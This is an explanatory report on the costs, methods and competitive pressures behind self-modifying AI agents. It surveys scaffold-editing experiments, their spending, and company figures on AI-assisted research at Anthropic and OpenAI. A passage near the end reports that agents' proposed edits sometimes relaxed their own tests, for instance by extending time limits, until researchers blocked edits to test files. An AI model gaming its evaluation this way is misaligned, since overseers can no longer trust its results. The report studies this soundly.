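# Whether cost and competition limit who can build self-modifying AI agents

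## What self-modifying agents are and what it takes to build one

A self-modifying AI agent is an AI system that changes its own software, trained parameters or the process that trains its successor, and then runs on the changed version. The idea goes back to the early 1960s, but working examples are recent because language models have become good enough at programming to rewrite the programs that call them only in the last few years. Over the same period, the largest AI companies have begun using their current models for parts of the work on their next ones. The money and computing power needed to build a self-modifying agent depend mostly on which part of the system changes.

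### Base models, scaffolds and agents

A present-day agent consists of a base model and the software around it, called the scaffold or, in some papers, the harness. The base model is a large neural network that takes in text (often images too) and produces text, including computer code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the network. Training sets the weights by running the network over very large amounts of data and adjusting them little by little, and it is the expensive stage. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less per use and does not change the weights. By itself, a base model has no memory from one call to the next and cannot open a file or start a program. The scaffold is ordinary software that provides these abilities.

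*SIA* (2026), which presents a system that changes both, lists the pieces. In an agent that repairs a bug, for example, the task is set out in a system prompt, fixed text that precedes every call to the model. When the model's reply contains a request to open a file, tool-dispatch code opens the file and passes the contents back. Answer-extraction code puts the model's last reply into the format the test requires, and a grader, which is a deterministic program, scores the result.

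*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), represents an agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Self-improvement is a step from one pair to the next that meets two conditions: the agent's own activity supplies the signal for the change, such as test results or proposed edits, and the change lasts. An agent that tries a plan, fails and tries another doesn't meet the second condition, because it has changed only its temporary working state, which disappears when the task ends. If it writes the lesson into its permanent instructions, it has modified itself. An outside training program can carry out the update under this definition, as long as the agent's own behaviour generated the data.

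### Three levels of self-modification

At the scaffold level, the base model stays fixed and the agent rewrites the software around it. For example, a coding agent might only be able to edit a file by rewriting all of it, which often damages long files. The agent writes a tool that replaces a single line and adds it to its own code, and the next version uses that tool. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces a line of such agents back to SICA, which used basic file-editing tools to modify its own codebase and then scored better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). ADAS, a somewhat earlier system, falls just outside the definition because it had one agent write the code of others without necessarily changing itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of self-edited agents, meets the definition.

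A builder at this level needs access to a capable model (usually through a paid online service), a computer that can run the edited code safely, and a set of tasks with a scorer. The model's weights can stay on someone else's servers. Ren and colleagues point out that scaffold changes are also typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes. Most of the running cost is inference, because each new version has to attempt the test tasks before the builder knows whether it is better.

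*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues, however, that a model with fixed weights has a maximum performance that no scaffold it makes for itself can exceed, so a search over scaffolds eventually levels off. The paper concedes that the levelling-off in its data could have another cause, and that no one has yet run the decisive experiment, which would hold the weights fixed at scale and vary only the scaffold. If the argument holds, entry at the scaffold level is cheap, but the builder still depends on whoever trains the base model.

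An agent can get past that ceiling by changing its weights. In a system named SEAL, researchers trained a model to write its own data for fine-tuning, a short further round of training that changed the model's weights. But SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declined as the self-edits accumulated, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a model writes programs that edit its weights. One example program compares the network's internal activity on questions it answered wrongly with its activity on questions it answered correctly, then removes the difference from the output of chosen layers. An automatic grader accepts or rejects each edit after testing the edited model on hidden problems. The editing model receives the scores but not the problems, which makes it harder to tailor an edit to the test.

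*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes a borderline case. An agent writes small modules, such as extra neurons, into a second model without training it. In 54 of 55 sessions, the finished modules left that model's original weights unchanged. Because the agent modifies a separate model, this becomes self-modification only if someone gives the agent access to its own weights.

All of these methods require a copy of the weights. Companies that sell access to closed models don't release theirs, so an outside builder has to start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. *SIA* uses OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The builder also needs chips that can hold the model and, for most methods, train it. The number of chips needed varies widely. The implants in *Don't Train It, Write It* load in MLX, Apple's framework for its own computers, which suggests that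 modest hardware can be enough for some host models, although the agent that writes the implants also costs money to run.

At the research level, AI systems do the work that produces the next model. They change the new model's design, data and training code, while the current model's weights can stay unchanged. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). A small example is a test that Anthropic gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run faster by repeatedly rewriting and timing it.

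In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed AI system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that AI companies do not report systematically on how much of their research they have automated, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI is speeding it up. Anthropic reports that humans are still better than AI at choosing goals and judging which results to trust.

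A builder working at this level needs a full research programme, and to matter at the frontier it has to be a frontier developer, an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The programme needs computing power, or compute, for three purposes. Training compute is used for the run that produces the model, and researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Experiment compute is used to test ideas before that run. Inference compute is used to run the finished models, including those that act as research agents. The programme also needs data and skilled staff.

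### Recursive self-improvement and self-sustaining acceleration

The British statistician I. J. Good considered both cost and rivalry when he wrote about the research level, long before anyone could attempt it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed to educate a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, and he estimated a price from the number of neurons in the human cortex. He also imagined that the first two machines might be in America and Russia. He expected them to join into one, but he thought there should eventually be a single machine under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

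Later writers took up the argument in Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good gave no mechanism, but *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described one in theory. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works through candidate rewrites of the machine's own code until it can prove that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected value than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding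 a better rewrite later, so the machine does not simply accept the first small gain. Requiring proof is a severe limitation, because the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove within its time and memory. Nobody can write such a proof for a change to a large language model's prompts, and present-day agents test their changes instead. Testing is feasible, but it uses compute and gives evidence only about the tasks in the test.

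Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, is a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved system carries out the next round. Some companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to better models, and others only to a fully autonomous process, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic uses the term narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds the condition "given enough compute".

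To avoid this confusion, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates four ideas. A feedback loop means that a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, which is true of most technologies. R&D automatability means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, though a laboratory may reach this point and still employ people. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems can speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. An intelligence explosion, in the paper's strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

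Good's argument is weakest in the step from automation to acceleration. Progress here means gains in algorithmic efficiency, which rises as less training compute is needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a fully automated laboratory has an efficiency of 100 on some scale and adds 10 points a month, or 10%. When it later reaches 200, its better models add 15 points a month, but proportional growth has dropped to 7.5% because the remaining improvements are harder to find. For proportional growth to accelerate, a 1% rise in efficiency has to increase the points added each month by more than 1%.

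Economists call such a ratio of percentage changes an elasticity. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, the condition is a + b × c > 1, where all three terms are elasticities. Here a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the flow of further improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that flow, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. Automating research raises b, but not necessarily by enough to meet the condition. In the group's rough calibration, a + b × c is below 1 for now, though rising.

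The elasticities can also fall along the way. Suppose that training has two necessary steps, each taking half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needed no compute, the total would only halve, and the spurt would end there. Experiment compute, data and human judgement can limit progress in the same way, depending on how easily other inputs can replace them (the elasticity of substitution). Anthropic has already encountered a mild form of this problem, when its models wrote more code and human review became a bottleneck. It expects that under full recursive self-improvement the pace would depend entirely on available compute and on how quickly the systems find efficiencies. Access to compute would then matter more than it does today, unless the efficiencies came fast enough to offset a shortage.

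In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) similarly compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile in which each split atom sets off on average k others. The reaction dies out if k is below one and explodes if k is well above one. A self-modifying agent could follow any of the three paths he sketched, an "intelligence fizzle", a gradual "combustion" or an explosion, depending on how much further improvement each improvement produces.

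### Who builds, and under what pressure

Whether cost and competition limit the building of such agents is three separate questions. The first is who can afford to build one, and the answer may differ sharply between a scaffold, an open-weight model and a frontier research programme. The second is whether competition changes the number and kind of builders. It may attract investors and new entrants, or make keeping up so expensive that only a few remain. A company that releases its weights to win users also equips builders who could never have trained the model. The third is whether competition makes builders choose riskier capabilities or do less safety work. In the extreme case, a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety work because it expects the others to do so. These questions can have different answers. For example, two rich companies may compete intensely while high costs exclude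 everyone else, or many hobbyists may edit scaffolds without competing with each other.

Each kind of evidence has a characteristic weakness. Published experiments can establish that a method works on particular tasks, but they provide little evidence of whether the gains continue at frontier scale. Company reports come from the people with the best view of frontier research, who also choose what to disclose and have an interest in how it looks. Cost accounts can show how much was spent on a past training run, but changes in algorithmic efficiency keep altering what the next one will need. Market data show how fast a capability spreads, though a developer that copies it cheaply may have been unable to develop it first. Economic and game-theory models make the logic explicit and show which assumptions drive a result, but they can't establish whether those assumptions hold. In behavioural experiments,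 researchers can vary the rivalry and keep the rest constant, which is the cleanest available test of cause and effect, but the participants have far less at stake than a company does. The stakes are real when companies and governments act, but nobody can observe the same firm without its rivals, and a rushed launch usually has more than one cause. Earlier technology races have known outcomes, but there are few of them, and their resemblance to AI is disputed.

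## Published experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

In 2025 a research group spent about $22,000 on one run of an agent that edits its own scaffold. A year later another group did a similar run for $34. Both groups used an already trained base model and did not change its weights, so neither figure includes the cost of training. The groups also used different test problems and different models, which explains much of the drop in cost.

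### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops his requirement that each rewrite be proved beneficial. The system instead tests each rewrite on programming problems. It starts with one simple coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. Over 80 iterations, it produces 80 new agents and stores the usable ones in an archive.

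Each iteration begins by selecting a parent agent from the archive, with probability proportional to a weight w = s × h. The factor s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) rises steeply with α, the share of test problems the agent has solved. The factor h = 1 / (1 + n) falls with n, the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the problems and has no such children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them and also has no such children has a weight of about 0.05, so it is a tenth as likely to be selected. Once the better agent has four such children, its weight drops to 0.1. Strong agents with few working children are therefore the most likely to be selected, but weak agents always keep some chance.

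A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a problem the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, producing the child.

Testing is done in stages to save money. The child first attempts 10 problems, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects, a child attempts another 140 if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's best two. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, including those that did worse than their parents. This mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that did worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56.

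After 80 iterations the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and a cheaper model, o3-mini, attempted the exercises. The SWE-bench result roughly matched that of OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 problems. The best closed commercial agents of the time scored higher.

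The edits were ordinary software engineering. One child agent could now view part of a file instead of all of it. Another now rejected a solution if it was empty or changed only the test files, and tried again, making up to three attempts in all. Later agents generated several solutions and had a model choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which mattered. The Polyglot scores in the table come from the smaller set of exercises they used during the search, of which the starting agent solved 14.0%.

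| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version where the starting agent makes every edit, the agents improve but the editor does not, so comparing it with the full system isolates the effect of self-modification. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 it gained on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore came from an unimproved editor trying many changes and keeping the useful ones. Letting better agents do the editing added the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The full system's Polyglot result was fairly stable, averaging 40.7% with a standard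 deviation of 2.3 points over three runs, but the paper reports no repeat runs for the reduced versions or for SWE-bench.

Anyone who has a scaffold's code can run it with a different base model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the problems, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, transferred much less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 36.8%, against the starting agent's 35.6%. Where a scaffold transfers, only the first builder has to pay for the search. Zhang and colleagues published their code, and later groups have started from it.

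### Why testing costs more than editing

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a full SWE-bench run costs about $22,000, and that a run without either self-improvement or the archive costs about $10,000. They also estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems costs $350, which allows a rough breakdown of the spending.

Only 51.3% of the 80 children could still edit code. About 41 therefore took the 60-problem test, for about $14,350, and the other 39 stopped after 10 problems, for about $2,275. Together these tests cost about $16,600, compared with $28,000 if all 80 children had attempted 60 problems. That left about $5,400 of the run's $22,000 bill for the 200-problem tests (about $820 for each agent's extra 140 problems) and for all diagnosis and editing. Even if no agent had taken the longest test, diagnosis and editing could have averaged at most about $67 per child.

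This estimate is rough. The same calculation gives about $12,000 for a run of either reduced version, somewhat above the reported $10,000, probably because a flat $350 overstates the cost of testing weak agents. The researchers observed that stronger agents cost more to run. The reduced versions were also cheaper because a smaller share of their children (32.5%) reached the 60-problem test.

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, measured the steps separately. Their system, SIFT, adds a language model as a judge, which compares the code of two agents and picks the more promising one. Their figures are for cheaper models and for Polyglot.

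| Step | Model | Cost | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one edit | gpt-5-mini | $0.12 | 0.186 |
| One comparison by the judge | gpt-5.4 | $0.044 | 0.0042 |
| Testing one agent on 50 exercises | o3-mini | $6.00 | 2.6 |

Testing an edit costs 50 times as much as making it, because an edit is one programming job and a test consists of 50 such jobs. A builder who wants a cheaper search therefore has to test less or get more information out of each test.

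### Cheaper searches

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, allocates its tests more selectively. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses a parent by that agent's own score, but a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Wang and colleagues therefore count the successes and failures of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. For a clade with S successes and F failures, the search draws a random number from a distribution with mean (1 + S) / (2 + S + F), and it expands the clade with the highest draw. Three successes in four attempts give a mean of 0.67, and 30 in 40 give 0.74 with a much narrower spread. A clade with few tests can still get the highest draw, so the search keeps exploring. The search also varies how many problems each agent attempts, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every agent at the same stage the same set.

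Fu and colleagues compared several systems, all using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5% after a search that took 347 CPU-hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 27.1%. Fu and colleagues object that an agent can look better than it is if it happens to draw easy problems, and their own system tests all agents on the same 50 exercises.

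SIFT gets its early information from the judge. After a child passes a quick check on four exercises, the judge compares its code with that of up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive, without access to test results. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for each agent, assuming that agent i beats agent j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). An agent of strength 3 should win three in four comparisons against an agent of strength 1. To pick the next parent, SIFT combines each agent's rank by strength with its rank by test score, and reduces the chance of choosing agents it has already used often.

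Ten comparisons take about two and a half minutes of computing time and cost 44 cents, so the search can begin editing a promising child while its tests are still running. Most of the speedup came from running edits and tests in parallel, with a further gain from the judge.

The cheapest runs used Qwen3-Coder-30B to attempt the exercises. With a larger Qwen model as editor and judge, the search cost $34.30, took 6.7 hours and raised the Polyglot score from 20.0% to 31.1%. With o3-mini attempting the exercises and gpt-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 14.2% to 35.1%. The paper's text gives the cost of that configuration as $150 for a search of up to 30 steps, while its resource table lists $86.80 for 20 steps. Three further runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without a judge, the system reached 29.8%, slightly below the 30.7% that Zhang and colleagues had reported.

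Most of the drop from $22,000 to $150 came from an easier benchmark and a cheaper model rather than a better search. The $22,000 run used SWE-bench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the $150 run used Polyglot and o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues had already estimated that testing an agent on 60 Polyglot exercises with o3-mini costs $5, a seventieth of the SWE-bench figure. At that price, testing all 80 children on 60 exercises each would have cost $400. CPU-hours are a better guide to the method's own contribution. Fu and colleagues report that their $34 run took 224 CPU-hours, about a tenth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's total.

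Cheap tests can also be unreliable. Fu and colleagues ran SIFT on Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used during the search. The agent with the best search score solved 19, but on the full benchmark it averaged 28.1% over three tests, against 29.2% for the starting agent. The agent the judge rated highest had solved only 18 tasks in the search but averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. A search without the judge produced an agent that also solved 19 of the 50 tasks but then scored 29.2%, the same as the starting agent. These are single searches, so the advantage of the judge is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that small tests can mislead, because two of the three apparent improvements disappeared on the full benchmark.

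In one of the failures, the agent with the best search score had gained a tool for verifying its own answers, but a setting left the tool switched off by default. The score did not reflect this, and the judge found it by reading the code.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, try to predict an edit's value before running it. They convert the text of each proposed edit into eight numbers and add the test score of the agent being edited. A linear formula uses these to predict how well the edited agent will do. At each of 24 steps, the system proposes eight edits and tests only the one with the highest prediction. The system must first make and test 96 edits to fit the formula.

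Despite the paper's title, this method does not reduce the cost. Every method in the comparison used the same number of test attempts, 9,280 per run on Polyglot, and the new method used more than four fifths of them to fit the formula. Its results were somewhat better. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, the predicted edits led to a score of 87.0%, against 85.1% for the Huxley-Gödel selection rule and 81.2% for the starting scaffold. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so there may be no difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same exercises, the new method scored 86.6% and the Huxley-Gödel rule 86.5%.

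### Agents that edit the editing procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnosed failures using instructions that people wrote and the agent could not change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work under test, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including its own code. This ability matters most outside programming, where an agent that becomes better at its task doesn't necessarily become better at editing code.

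The researchers, several of whom worked at Meta, ran each method five times. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Hyperagents also learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and their accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and a coin toss would score about 50%. An existing human-designed AI reviewer reached 63%.

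A further experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. The researchers took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, kept them fixed, and used them to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 iterations, the transferred meta agents raised the grader's accuracy from 0% to about 63%, while the original meta agent produced no improvement. The transferred meta agents had added a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked, both useful for any task.

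The advantage shrank when the researchers let the meta agents keep changing. After 200 iterations, systems that started with a transferred program reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The learned editing skills therefore saved iterations and money, but there is little evidence that they led to a better final agent. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

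### Training code and training data

All these systems leave the base model's weights unchanged. Some cheap experiments do train a network, but usually not the agent's own. In the robotics part of *Hyperagents*, for example, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's movements, and a training program uses the scores to teach a separate network, the robot's controller, to walk. In a test with a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible, the best agents scored 0.372, slightly above a standard reward function's 0.348.

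Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is closer to the work of an AI company. Its agent tunes a small training script on one machine. An individual can afford this because the model being trained is small. Training it does not change the larger model that runs the agent, so the agent is not modifying its own weights. An agent could practise the skills of AI research this way, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

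SEAL writes its own fine-tuning data and changes its own weights, so each trial involves a round of training as well as a test. A builder who restores saved weights to undo a bad edit also loses whatever later training added.

### Whether low cost means that anyone can build one

At the scaffold level, money is no longer a serious obstacle. A student can afford a run at $34 or $150, and for *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, the first author had support from a student research grant at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These prices leave out salaries and discarded trial runs, but even $22,000 is small for a company or a university laboratory. Builders are limited much more by their dependence on a base model that someone else has trained.

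In experiments by Darzi and colleagues, changing the base model raised scores more than improving the scaffold did. With the same starting scaffold, GPT-4o solved 22.0% of their Polyglot test exercises and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, solved 57.4%. The best scaffold search added 6.4 points for GPT-4o and 7.8 for Claude. GPT-4o with its best self-written scaffold therefore still scored 29 points below Claude with the starting scaffold.

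This dependence can also make experiments hard to repeat exactly. Fu and colleagues couldn't use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the edits when they repeated the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot experiment, because it had been withdrawn, so they used gpt-5-mini instead. A model with downloadable weights, such as Qwen, which they also ran, avoids this problem, though somebody still had to train it.

People also still control the search, partly for safety. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Hyperagents can change far more of their own code, but in the main experiments they could not change the evaluator, the test problems, the number of iterations, the base model or the choice of parents. Fu and colleagues found that the diagnosing model's proposed changes sometimes relaxed the test itself, for instance by extending its time limits, and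 they had to block edits to the test files. Without this precaution, a builder might pay for a long search and get an agent that had only made its own test easier.

It is unclear whether more money would buy much more improvement at this level. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, progress tapered off quickly when the starting agent made every edit. The full system was still improving when its run ended, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have improved it further. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that there is a ceiling on improvement. If so, a builder can raise it by switching to a better base model, and the jump to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is consistent with this. But such a gain comes from the company that trained the new model, and the agent's own modifications only help it use that model.

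A self-modifying agent could in principle escape this dependence by training its own successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine's design allows this, because an agent that can rewrite any program could rewrite the script that trains its base model. Zhang and colleagues left this step out, which kept their experiment affordable. They cite the computing cost of training such models and the added complexity as reasons.

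## What companies and researchers report about AI that helps build its successor

At the largest AI companies, agents already do part of the work of producing a new base model, under human direction. Nearly everything outsiders know about this work comes from the companies. The published figures mostly measure activity, such as code written or tasks finished, which is easier to count than progress.

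### Anthropic's figures

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. The company suspects this is also somewhat too high.

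Even so, eight times the code could mean a large gain in research. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, put the figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Suppose, for example, that output is the square root of the product of code and all other research work. Eight times the code, with other work unchanged, then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If each new line is worth only half an old one, output doubles, and if it is worth a quarter, output rises by a factor of 1.4. Kwa assumed that new lines are as good as old ones. Many of Anthropic's staff think this has recently become true, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

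Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and the scoring. In Anthropic's standard test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speedups of real training runs, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was.

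Anthropic also had a team of agents work on an open research problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matches the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matches the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. That is less than the cost of one SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so a small laboratory could afford a similar project. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A researcher without access to a frontier model could not have discovered that the result failed to transfer cleanly.

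Choosing what to do next remains harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models only the work before it, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. This comparison favours the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

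In September 2026 Anthropic combined Slack messages and other work records into a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" a piece of work (AL4) if it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and "collaborates" (AL3) if it does large portions under close direction. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

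These figures measure shares of work, which may not match shares of progress, because one good decision about what to train may matter more than a hundred well-executed experiments. The index does show how quickly people are moving from directing AI closely to supervising it. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, far more than people could watch individually. Software checks each action before it runs, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. During one sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research.

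### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision. Jack Clark of Anthropic made a bolder forecast, telling Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

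OpenAI's definition allows considerable human help. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI also published what its researchers' use of agents would cost at the prices it charges outside customers. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. The researcher at the 90th percentile uses roughly as much in three days as the $22,000 run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. OpenAI presumably pays less than its list price, but a rival laboratory buying access would pay that price. These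 figures exclude the compute for the experiments that the agents set up.

For every eight-hour day of human work, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures the work researchers hand over, not the number of researchers the agents could replace. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly since 2025, so agents may not be the only cause.

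### Whether research is getting faster

Much less is known about other developers. Sarma and colleagues note that several frontier laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but none systematically discloses how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments or how many of its improvements originated with an AI system. Outsiders therefore cannot place Google, xAI, Microsoft or the Chinese developers on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic has urged other companies to publish similar figures using a public method, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Independent accounts are so scarce that TIME's Billy Perrigo (2026) introduced one in October as "a rare look" in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*.

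The companies also have a financial interest in these numbers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its June figures, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Investors may pay more for a company whose products seem to be speeding up its own research. Anthropic may also have a reason to report a low figure, because its safety policy contains warning thresholds for this kind of acceleration.

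Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

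METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results, published in November. METR measured pace with an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. They saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

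| Measure at Anthropic | Who measured it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic | 8 |
| Output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Staff, in Anthropic's poll | about 4 |
| Output with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | Staff, in informal polls and interviews reported by METR | about 12 |
| Effect of AI on the pace of research, August 2026 | Anthropic | just under 2 |
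| Rise in benchmark index since October 2025, against the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 |

The staff estimates are the weakest evidence in the table. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and people's poor judgment of such effects. But part of the gap between 12 and 1.9 may be real. A person can finish the same tasks many times faster while the model improves only twice as fast, if experiments still take as long to run or the remaining improvements are harder to find.

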